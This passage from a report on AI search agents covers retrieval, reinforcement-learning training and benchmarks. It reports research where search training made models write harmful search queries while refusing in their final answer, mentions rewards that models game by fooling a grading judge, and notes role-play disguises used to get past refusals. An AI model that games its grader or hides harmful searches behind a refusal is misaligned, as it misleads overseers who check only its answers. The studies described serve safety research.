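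With that smaller model, Vuong and colleagues also tested the parts of *CORE* separately. Ordinary passage search scored 62.61%. The token-by-token ranking and short extracts raised this to 70.84%, and the options to expand an extract and skip repeats raised it to 80.12%. Since the ranking and extracts were introduced together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Splitting the work among sub-agents

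Another way to keep the context short is to give parts of the question to separate agents, each with its own context. *MindSearch 思·索* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which a planner breaks the question into smaller ones and hands each to a searcher. The searcher reads the web pages and sends the planner only a summary. When the smaller questions don't depend on each other, the searchers can work at the same time, and the system could go through more than 300 pages in under three minutes.

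In the Carrow Head run, one searcher would find the engineer and a second would then look for the bridge. Splitting the work would save little time, because the second searcher needs the first one's answer. But it would save tokens, because the second searcher would never read the history site and the planner would never read the article on the wrong Marsh. If each searcher starts with 2,000 tokens, the two would together process about 109,000 tokens without caching, and the planner would process a few thousand more.

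Chen, Liu and colleagues found that a searcher could miss useful information if it received only its own small question, so they also gave it the original question and the earlier answer its question built on. On three sets of questions that take one or more linked steps, GPT-4o averaged 59.8% with *MindSearch*, 55.1% with a single ReAct-style loop and 53.5% with no search. On the longest questions, which need four linked facts, GPT-4o scored higher from memory alone (20.0%) than with *MindSearch* (14.6%) or the single loop (13.3%). In a separate comparison with two commercial products, human judges found *MindSearch*'s answers deeper and broader but no more factually accurate.

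These results are for a 2024 model, and current systems use far more sub-agents. Anthropic reports that in its tests Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds, and sometimes more than a thousand.

### Letting the model write a program

In an ordinary search loop, the model sees every result before it acts again, which is wasteful when it already knows its next ten requests. The search company Perplexity proposed an alternative called Search as Code, in which the model writes a program that runs many searches, combines the results, saves full pages to files, and returns only selected parts to the context. *OpenSAC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides a free version for coding agents.

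In one recorded run, an agent had to collect six monthly labour statistics for four US states over the first half of 2024. It searched for the relevant data series in one batch and looked at the results. It then wrote a second program that downloaded the figures from government databases and sorted them into a table of 24 rows. The model still had to choose its sources after the first batch, but it didn't need to read each download in full.

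Liu and colleagues compared *OpenSAC* with the built-in web search of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the same model for both. They tested them on BrowseComp, which asks for single facts that are hard to find, and WideSearch, which asks for whole tables. The WideSearch score combines the share of the correct rows that the agent found with the share of the agent's rows that were correct.

| | Built-in search | OpenSAC | Change in time | Change in tokens |
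|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (169 tasks) | 82.3% | 85.2% | −30.3% | −37.8% |
| WideSearch (166 tasks) | 60.6% | 59.8% | −29.5% | −13.8% |

The savings are clearer than any change in quality. On BrowseComp, Liu and colleagues found 14 questions that only *OpenSAC* got right and nine that only the built-in search got right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two setups also used different search services, which may explain some of the questions that only one of them got right.

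Programs help most when the searches don't depend on each other. In the Carrow Head run, a program could have opened both pages about Edwin Marsh at once and returned only the passages that mention a lighthouse. But the model couldn't have written the query about Sele until it had read the museum's page.

### Why ordinary search engines suit a loop poorly

An agent's query is one step in a longer search, but most search engines treat each query as a complete request and usually don't know what the agent has already read. In the *ITER* study, Chen and colleagues found that when a page the agent had already opened came up again, it ranked first 44% of the time. A person can skip a familiar link at a glance, but for an agent it takes up room in the context that a new page could have used.

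Agents also word their queries in ways that don't fit what is on the web. In *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that some queries are so broad that they return mostly irrelevant pages, and others so specific that they return almost nothing. In one agent's runs on GAIA, the similarity between the queries and the extracts they returned differed between successful and failed runs. This doesn't prove that bad queries caused the failures, since a hard question could lead to both. Yu and colleagues propose sending a few trial queries first, scoring how well the results match, and adjusting the next sub-question accordingly. They report better accuracy on four sets of questions, though the trial queries add searches.

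### Giving the search engine the agent's reasoning

A search agent usually writes down why it is searching just before it does so, but an ordinary search engine receives only the query. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a retriever that receives both. It turns the agent's latest reasoning and query into a single list of numbers and looks for documents with similar lists.

In one example, an agent trying to identify a musician from several clues sends the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". A standard retriever treats this as a search for video game studios. The agent's reasoning shows that it wants an artist who recorded a piece of music in a studio's back room, probably in the progressive house style. It also shows that an earlier search identified the award in question as a Grammy. With this information, the search finds the right artist, Otto Knows.

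To train the retriever, Chen, Ma and colleagues ran an agent on questions with known answers and saved its reasoning and query at each search. A language model given the answer then ranked the documents, which produced 5,238 examples of what a good search should return. On BrowseComp-Plus, the Tongyi-DeepResearch agent answered 68% of questions correctly with *AgentIR*, compared with 52% with a standard retriever twice the size and 37% with BM25, an older method that matches words. The agent also needed fewer searches with *AgentIR*, about 24 per question compared with 29 and 31.

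The reasoning accounts for only part of this gain. In a version of the test where the agent could search but not open full documents, it answered 48.7% of questions correctly with the untrained retriever. Adding the reasoning without training raised this to 55.5%, training without the reasoning raised it to 59.4%, and doing both raised it to 66.3%.

Adding reasoning from earlier steps didn't help further. The latest reasoning often repeats what the agent has established without the guesses it has abandoned, while older reasoning is full of them. In the example, these guesses included Finland as the artist's country and the composer Jesper Kyd as the artist. Chen and colleagues call leaving out the older reasoning "forgetting as a feature".

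*ITER*'s retriever also receives the original question and the agent's earlier queries, and it is trained to rank documents lower once the agent has used them. With Tongyi-DeepResearch as the agent, the system scored 49.2% on BrowseComp-Plus. Leaving the already-used documents out of the training lowered the score to 43.5%.

The *ITER* study also tested *AgentIR* with the same agent and questions, but *AgentIR* scored 50.4% there rather than 68%, about the same as an *ITER* retriever of equal size (51.2%). *AgentIR*'s two scores aren't directly comparable, because the agent in the *ITER* study received much shorter extracts and a different model graded the answers. All three harnesses in the *CORE* test used *AgentIR* to find passages, so *CORE*'s lead was in addition to any gain from *AgentIR*. The researchers controlled the search engine in each of these tests. A developer who uses a commercial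 search engine can change the queries, but usually not how it ranks results.

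## How are models trained to search, and what does that do to their refusals?

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach a model to search, training it on questions with known answers. This works well, but the model's score often depends only on its final answer. In experiments on small open models, this training could make the models write more harmful search queries when a user asked for something dangerous, even if every training question was harmless.

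### The base case: Search-R1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) described a simple form of this training that later researchers often build on. They started mostly from the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model could search at any point in its reasoning. Each search returned the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a run lasted at most four actions.

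The training questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, a set whose questions need facts from more than one article. A run scored 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't. This is an outcome reward, so the steps leading to the answer don't affect the score. The model learned to search without human demonstrations, which OpenAI's contractors had provided for WebGPT.

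After training, the larger model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets, five of which were not used in training. An untrained model with one-off retrieval averaged 30.4%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine averaged 27.6%. The search-trained model also searched more often as training went on.

### What the training maximises

In shortened notation, the training in *Search-R1* looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this quantity as large as possible:

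$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first part is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

- $x$ is a question from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is everything that follows it in the run: the reasoning, the queries, the retrieved passages and the answer.
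- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The probability of a run is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{R})$, where $\mathcal{R}$ stands for the search engine, because what the model writes next depends on what the search engine has returned.
- $r(x,y)$ is the score of the run, here 1 or 0. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many questions and many attempts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model in training have moved from those of the copy.
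- $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Jin and colleagues used 0.001, so the model could change a good deal if that earned it more correct answers.

### Why the update leaves out retrieved text

Training adjusts the probability of tokens in a run, but the model wrote only some of them. The rest are Wikipedia passages that the search engine returned. If the update included those passages, a correct answer would make the model more likely to write them itself and a wrong answer would make it less likely to, which wouldn't teach it to search.

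Jin and colleagues therefore gave each token $y_t$ a marker $I(y_t)$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. Only tokens marked 1 count in the update. The model still reads the retrieved text and bases its next words on it. When they included the retrieved tokens in the update, the larger model's average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, and the smaller model's from 30.3% to 26.2%.

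### A worked example

Training needs a way to turn scores into updates. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ scores $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose a model attempts the Carrow Head lighthouse question four times.

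| Attempt | What the model does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the article on the wrong Edwin Marsh, then finds the right one and answers 1879 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Finds the bridge with good queries, but trusts an extract and answers 1878 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Never finds the bridge and guesses | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Goes straight to the right pages and answers 1879 | 1 | +1 |

The mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and a wrong one has −1. Training makes every token the model wrote in attempts 1 and 4 more likely, and those it wrote in attempts 2 and 3 less likely. The algorithm also limits each update. With the settings in *Search-R1*, moving a token's probability by more than 20% in the favoured direction doesn't improve the training objective any further.

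All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training reinforces the decision to open the useless encyclopedia page in attempt 1 as strongly as the query that found the bridge. It also makes the good queries in attempt 2 less likely because of a mistake at the very end. Over thousands of questions, some of this evens out, since useless steps turn up in failed attempts too. But if a step wastes time without affecting the answer, the reward does not discourage it.

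*Search-R1* includes a real example of such a step. The trained model was asked where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. Its first search identified the singer as Britney Spears, and its second gave her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location, although it already had the city and state. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as the model checking its own work, but it could equally be a wasteful habit. An outcome reward would be the same in either case.

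### Giving credit to the right steps

Jin and colleagues mostly used an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which can give different steps different credit. A second model, the critic, predicts the final score from the text so far. With their settings, a token's advantage is roughly the actual score minus that prediction. Once the birthplace is in the context, a good critic already predicts a high score, so an extra search gets almost no credit. But the critic takes time to train. GRPO learned faster in their experiments, but its reward collapsed in some long runs, while PPO stayed stable.

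Several papers from 2026 keep GRPO's comparison between attempts and try to divide the credit more finely. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) adjusts the advantage for each part of a run, so that a useful search in a failed attempt still gets some positive credit. A correct answer that isn't supported by what the model found gets slightly less than full credit.

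*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) addresses the case where every attempt at a question fails. Every score then equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. The method therefore also tracks the documents the model has gathered after each search. It always counts three searches, even if the model stops sooner, because averaging over only the searches made would reward the model for stopping after one lucky result.

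Better credit assignment during training doesn't guarantee better search queries. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared models before and after training with four methods of assigning credit. With three of the four, the trained models' queries retrieved less of the relevant material. Models with weaker or less varied queries made up for it by searching more times. A trained search agent's accuracy may therefore come more from repeated searching than from well-worded queries.

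### How OpenAI trained deep research

Companies publish much less about how they train their search products. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) outlines how the company trained deep research. OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks and used reinforcement learning on them to teach the model to search, click, scroll and interpret files. The model also learned to run calculations in Python and to combine many websites into a report.

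Some tasks had a known answer, so software could grade them automatically. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. A reasoning model graded the responses against the known answers or the rubrics. Exact matching, as in *Search-R1*, can't score a long report, because two good reports on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common.

OpenAI also trained the model on safety data, reusing the data from its earlier model o1 and adding new examples specific to browsing. *Search-R1* had no equivalent step.

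### Making questions that are hard enough

A model learns most from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If only one of the four attempts in the example had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect. As models improve, developers need harder questions, and people write them slowly. In *SearchArt* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Huawei describes a way to produce them automatically:

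1. Software picks obscure subjects from Wikipedia that a model is unlikely to know about from its general training.
2. An agent searches the web for facts about each subject and the things connected to it. It stores these in a graph, in which each link records a relation and its source.
3. The software samples parts of the graph and keeps the most complex ones, favouring those whose facts are scattered across many pages.
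4. A strong language model turns each part into a question. It disguises names, dates and places, so that nobody can find the answer by searching for an obvious clue.

Many of the resulting questions are too easy, ambiguous or wrong, so the team tests them. A baseline model first tries each question several times without searching, and the team drops or sets aside any question that it gets right even once. The same model then tries the remaining questions with search tools. The team favours those it still fails at least half the time, and gives them to a stronger agent. If that agent never reaches the expected answer, the team drops the question, because nobody can tell whether it is very hard or faulty. This keeps the data reliable but limits it to questions that the strongest available agent can already answer.

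To create open-ended tasks, the team collects survey articles and research reports, treats each as an example of a good answer, and has a language model work out what question the text would answer. The team also bases some questions on real requests from users of a search agent it put online.

The team first trained a model with 27 billion weights to imitate successful runs by larger models, and then used reinforcement learning. During that stage it found that many runs filled up the context with repetitive searches that turned up little. The reward therefore covers more than the answer:

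$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{turn}}$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ scores the answer, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if every tool call is valid. $R_{\text{turn}}$ is negative for very short runs, rises to 1 over a middle range, and falls below zero again for very long ones. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much format and length matter. The finished agent scored 70.06% on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can locate hard-to-find facts.

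A more complicated reward gives the model more ways to cheat. When fixed rules can't decide whether an answer is right, a language model judges it, and training may favour answers that fool the judge. *SearchArt* has an automatic auditor that looks for such cheating and adds the new tricks it finds to its instructions after each experiment. The team accepts an update to the auditor only if it catches at least 95% of a set of known cheats and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of honest runs.

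### Do refusals survive the training?

*SearchArt* bases its reward on correctness, format and length, and *Search-R1* uses correctness alone. Neither reward depends on whether a question is harmful. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests earlier, during instruction tuning, which also teaches them to follow other requests.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether those refusals last. They took instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and trained them to search much as Jin and colleagues had, on the same two sets of harmless questions. They then gave the models 1,170 harmful requests from four public test sets, on subjects such as cybercrime and fake news. They used 871 of the requests for the main tests and held back the other 299 for a separate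 check.

A judge model rated how firmly each response refused, how safe the response was overall, and how safe each search query was. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest. On a sample of 100 requests, human raters mostly agreed with the judge but gave somewhat lower scores, so the judge's scores may be slightly too high.

In normal use, the refusals held up after search training. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model's refusal score went from 91.8 to 92.5 with Wikipedia as the source, and from 95.8 to 91.1 with live web search. The model typically declined, offered something safer, such as the legal consequences of the act, and searched for that.

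The results changed when the model searched before it could refuse. With Wikipedia, the same model's query safety score fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a drop of 68.6%. The largest drop for Llama was 69.6%. The safety of whole responses fell less, by at most 31.8%. The trained models also tended to follow one harmful search with more specific ones until they found an answer, while models with only instruction tuning more often switched to a safer query and stopped.

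### How much of the drop comes from training?

The paper's abstract presents the 68.6% as a fall relative to the instruction-tuned model, but it is calculated from the search-trained model's own scores in normal use and when it has to search first. The instruction-tuned model also scores only about 36 or 37 when it has to search first, so much of the fall comes from this unusual condition, and search training adds to it.

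It is unclear exactly how much it adds. The score of 22.7 is the lowest from five versions of the test, and the other four gave scores between 28.8 and 46.0. But Yang and colleagues found that, on average, the trained model's queries were less safe than the instruction-tuned model's at each of the first five searches. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* reports that the decline can appear within 50 training steps and gives an older, larger figure for the drop in query safety, 82.4%.

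A less prominent result may matter more in practice. In normal use, with no forced search, the 14-billion-weight model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its queries. The 32-billion-weight model scored 96.0 and 51.0. Both could decline a request in the final response while searching for much of what the user had asked for, so someone who checks only that response would miss the unsafe searches.

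### Why harmless questions can have this effect

Yang and colleagues argue that this happens because the reward favours queries that closely follow the question. Such queries are a good way to find the answer to a trivia question, but when the request is harmful, the query is harmful too. Instruction tuning had taught the model to change the subject of the search in such cases, and nothing in the new training rewarded that habit.

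The penalty for moving away from the starting model offers little protection because training applies it only to harmless questions, so it doesn't directly preserve the model's old behaviour on harmful ones. GRPO also lowered query safety more than PPO did. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because GRPO gives every token in a successful run the same credit, including those in a query that just repeats the question.

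Yang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. As a model processes text, it computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. They averaged the hidden states at the start of harmful queries, did the same for harmless queries, and took the difference between the two averages. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states that is related to how harmful a query will be.

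Shifting the instruction-tuned Qwen model's hidden states along this direction while the model was running raised its query safety from 36.1 to 64.5, often because the model added words like "legal consequences" to its queries. After 200 steps of search training, the hidden states lay about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end of the direction as in the instruction-tuned model. In Qwen, this direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusal, which helps explain how a model can refuse and search for harmful material in the same response.

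### A penalty inside the reward

The remedy uses the same direction. Yang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score for each run:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot p_q, \qquad p_q = \max\left(0,\ \hat{h}_q \cdot \hat{d}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary score for a correct answer, $\hat{h}_q$ is the hidden state at the start of the query and $\hat{d}$ is the harmful direction. The two vectors are scaled to length 1. Their product $\hat{h}_q \cdot \hat{d}$ is positive when the hidden state points partly in the harmful direction. The weight $\lambda$ was 16. The hidden states come from a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, so training can't lower the penalty by changing how the model represents its queries.

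The method needs no harmful training examples, because about a tenth of the harmless queries point slightly in the wrong direction and trigger a small penalty. The method added 0.3% to the computation for each step and had little effect on accuracy. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference.

With the penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 for query safety when it had to search first, and Llama scored 24.8. Those scores are slightly better than the instruction-tuned models' 37.0 and 22.5, so the penalty undid the damage from search training but left the models about as weak in this condition as they were before it. Yang and colleagues didn't test the penalty against attackers who know about it and try to evade it.

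### Scoring the queries as well as the answer

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search agents give harmful answers when they aren't forced to search first. (Dong and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated test of whether unreliable pages can mislead an agent.) The table gives the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) on three sets of harmful requests. The requests in the third set, WildTeaming, use disguises such as role-play to get past a model's refusals.

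| | Redteaming Resistance | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| Search, no further training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| Search, trained for accuracy | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Search, trained with SafeSearch | 6.7% | 3.3% | 15.6% |

On the first two sets, giving the model a search engine did more harm than training it to use one. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text is part of the cause. A model may search for something harmless, such as court cases about a crime, and then summarise the operational details in them.

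Their training mixed about 79,000 ordinary questions with about 12,000 harmful requests. Answers to ordinary questions were scored for accuracy, as in *Search-R1*. For harmful requests, a judge model gave unsafe answers −1.5 and safe answers between 1 and 4, depending on how helpful they were. A safe answer could score high by explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative. Each search query also earned a small bonus if it was safe and a larger deduction if it wasn't.

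Compared with training for accuracy alone, this cut harmful answers by an average of more than 70% across the two models. Averaged over the three sets, the reduction was 84% for the 7-billion-weight model and 62% for the 3-billion-weight one. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same.

Harmful answers fell even further than with query scoring, to between 2.7% and 5.9%, when Zhan and colleagues scored only whether the final answer was safe. But the model then searched very little in response to harmful requests, and its safe answers were less helpful. Adding a reward for helpfulness brought back some of the harmful answers, and scoring the queries as well removed many of those. On WildTeaming, for example, the helpfulness reward led to 23.8% harmful answers without query scores and 15.6% with them.

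Simple filters did much less. Blocking unsafe queries from the agent trained for accuracy lowered its harmful share on the first set from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 31.7%. The agent could still write a harmful answer from harmless pages or from what it already knew.

A test by another team supports the general result but found a smaller effect. *COMPASS* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested the same 7-billion-weight model with a different judge. Averaged over three sets, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.4% without search to 61.4% with it, and to 67.4% after *Search-R1* training. SafeSearch cut that share by about half, to 31.7%, and the method in *COMPASS* did slightly better, at 27.8%. Zhan and colleagues had used the same judge model for training and testing, so their agent may partly have learned what that judge rates as safe.

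### Do these results apply to frontier systems?

None of these experiments involved a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and both model families date from 2024. Evidence on the effect of size is mixed. In *SafeSearch*, a search engine barely changed how often the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers: 11.8% compared with 10.5% on the first set, and 7.9% compared with 8.8% on the second. But Zhan and colleagues hadn't trained that model to search. Yang and colleagues trained models of 14 and 32 billion weights to search, and query safety fell sharply in both when the search came first.

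The difference in training probably matters more than the difference in size. Yang and colleagues studied the effects of search training that includes nothing about safety, while OpenAI included safety data when training deep research and trained the model further to refuse. In OpenAI's tests on StrongREJECT, deep research resisted attempts to get around its refusals better than GPT-4o but less well than o1. People hired to find weaknesses judged it safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons and safer than o3-mini in 45%, with all the models able to browse.

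These results show no general collapse of refusals, but they don't rule out the weakness that Yang and colleagues found. OpenAI compared deep research with its other products, not with the same model before search training. StrongREJECT also measured whether the model produced unsafe content, while the largest effect in the small models was on their search queries. One tester also got deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

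Yang and colleagues propose that the cause is a reward that ignores harm, which could affect a model of any size. The percentages from small models are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a frontier product, because that depends on the product's safety training and filters. They are more relevant to open models, because anyone can download one and train it to search with the published *Search-R1* code, which includes no safety data.

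## How well do search loops answer hard questions?

The best search agents now solve more than 80% of BrowseComp, a set of questions of which people solved only 30% when they had to keep trying for at least two hours. Part of that success comes from facts the models learned in training. The agents' scores fall sharply when the answer is recent or the search results are poor. On open-ended professional work, the agents still don't meet the standard of a good employee.

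### What the main tests measure

In April 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions. The question writers started with a fact, such as the name of a school, and described it through a set of clues that fits nothing else. One question is about a school, and its clues include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. None of the clues makes a good search query, but a candidate answer is quick to check, and a grader only has to compare a short answer with the correct one. However, a model that can guess the school from memory needs only a search or two to confirm it.

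GAIA, a benchmark on which AutoGPT did badly, covers more than search. Its tasks can also involve reading a file or doing a calculation, and each has one short answer.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from experts in many academic fields. It mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, but developers often report a second score for a model that can search the web and run code. DeepSearchQA, a newer test with 900 tasks, requires complete lists of answers, so an agent loses marks for missing answers and for including wrong ones.

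### Grading a long report

Exact matching doesn't work for long reports, so some tests have a judge compare reports from two systems. This produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on which systems take part. Other tests use rubrics, but having experts write good ones is slow and expensive.

In *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 build the tasks and the rubrics. The model started with a simple factual question and researched it. It then sorted its findings into a graph showing which steps depended on others, and used leads it hadn't followed to write a harder question. The process took an average of 14 rounds and produced 500 tasks with about 105 checkpoints each.

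The graph also sets how much each step counts. If there are $L$ final steps, on which nothing else depends, each starts with a weight of $1/L$. Working backwards, every step $v$ keeps its own weight $\tilde{w}_v$ and adds an equal share of that amount to each of the steps it directly depends on. The weights are then scaled to sum to 1, and the report's score is

$$S = \sum_v w_v s_v$$

where $w_v$ is the scaled weight of step $v$ and $s_v$ is the share of its checkpoints that the report meets. Here is an invented task about battery subsidies:

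| Step | Depends on | Weight before scaling | Scaled weight | Checkpoints met | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the subsidies paid | – | 0.25 | 0.125 | Half | 0.0625 |
| B. Find factory output | – | 0.75 | 0.375 | All | 0.375 |
| C. Judge whether subsidies raised output | A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 | All | 0.25 |
| D. Forecast next year's output | B | 0.5 | 0.25 | None | 0 |

The report scores about 69%. Factory output counts most because both conclusions rest on it.

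People who reviewed 100 of the tasks judged that every rubric covered the important points. But the checkpoints come from what GPT-5.5 found, so a report gets no credit for anything important that GPT-5.5 missed. Other OpenAI models may also have an advantage if they tend to research a subject the way GPT-5.5 does.

### Scores since early 2025

OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam at its launch (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Less than two years later, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those for the September models are from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. The score for Claude Mythos Preview is from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that collects Anthropic's results,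 and the GAIA score is from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | OpenAI deep research | 26.6% |
| 2025 | GAIA, public questions | Claude Opus 4 | 64.8% |
| February 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% |
| February 2026 | BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.7% |
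| February 2026 | BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.6% |
| April 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% |
| September 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% |
| September 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |
| November 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% |

Opus 4.6 had the best BrowseComp score when Anthropic released it. In March 2026 MiroMind (2026), a company that builds research agents, announced that its MiroThinker-H1 had beaten Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the test.

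Humanity's Last Exam also leaves the top models less and less room to improve their scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy test, and the company's current index uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of questions.

Developers usually run these tests in their own harnesses, and the harness affects the result. In the *CORE* experiments, the choice of harness moved GPT-5.4's score by about 10 points. On coding tests, the research group Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 15 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A gap of a few points between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

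### How much does searching add?

The simplest way to measure how much search helps is to take the search tool away. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with six recent models on four tests, including BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model tried every question four times, and a question counted as solved if any answer was right. Without tools, the models solved 20.4% to 62.0% of the questions, depending on the model and test.

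Four tries make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. If it has a chance $p$ of getting a question right on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

which is 34% when $p$ is only 10%. So MiniMax M2.5, which solved 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory in four tries, might get as little as 14% in one. That is still a lot for a test of browsing.

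The table compares two of these models with two of Anthropic's. Fable 5.1's score without tools comes from Tabbit, a website that summarised Anthropic's results.

| Model and test | Without tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, BrowseComp (four tries) | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, BrowseComp (four tries) | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
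| Claude Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

MiniMax and DeepSeek had similar final scores on BrowseComp, but DeepSeek got much more of its score from searching, which a ranking by those scores would not show.

Tools added only a few points on Humanity's Last Exam, and not all of those came from search, since the models could also run code. Most of the progress on that test since 2025 must therefore come from models that know more and reason better. Scores with tools are not enough, on their own, to work out how much of the rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 came from the tools and how much from the model.

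Developers can also keep the same search tool and change how long the model may use it. Anthropic tested its models on BrowseComp with limits from 1 million to 10 million total tokens, while the harness summarised the context as they worked. Opus 4.6 finished most questions well within the limit, but the extra tokens helped substantially on the hardest ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5. Dividing the work among several agents added less than 3 points.

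Taking more steps doesn't always help an agent answer a hard question. MiroMind reports that when a checker reviewed each of its agent's decisions, the agent took about 82% fewer steps and scored 26.4 points higher on a difficult part of BrowseComp. The company is describing its own product, but the result fits the evidence that agents waste many of their searches.

### Questions that no model has seen

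*LiveBrowseComp* then introduced 335 new questions, each depending on something published in the previous 90 days. The questions draw on databases of films, video games, sports, earthquakes, software flaws and news, and leave out events that had received wide coverage. Checkers threw out any question that someone could solve within 30 minutes or answer from older pages.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, all 11 models in the main test scored lower than they did on BrowseComp in the same harness. The scores below are averages over four tries.

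| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that memory raises models' BrowseComp scores, and that scores on the new questions are a better guide to how a search agent will do on an obscure event from last month.

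The rankings changed less than the paper suggests. DeepSeek v3.2 overtook several other open models, but the four commercial models took the top four places on the new questions and four of the top five on BrowseComp. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, which is fairly strong.

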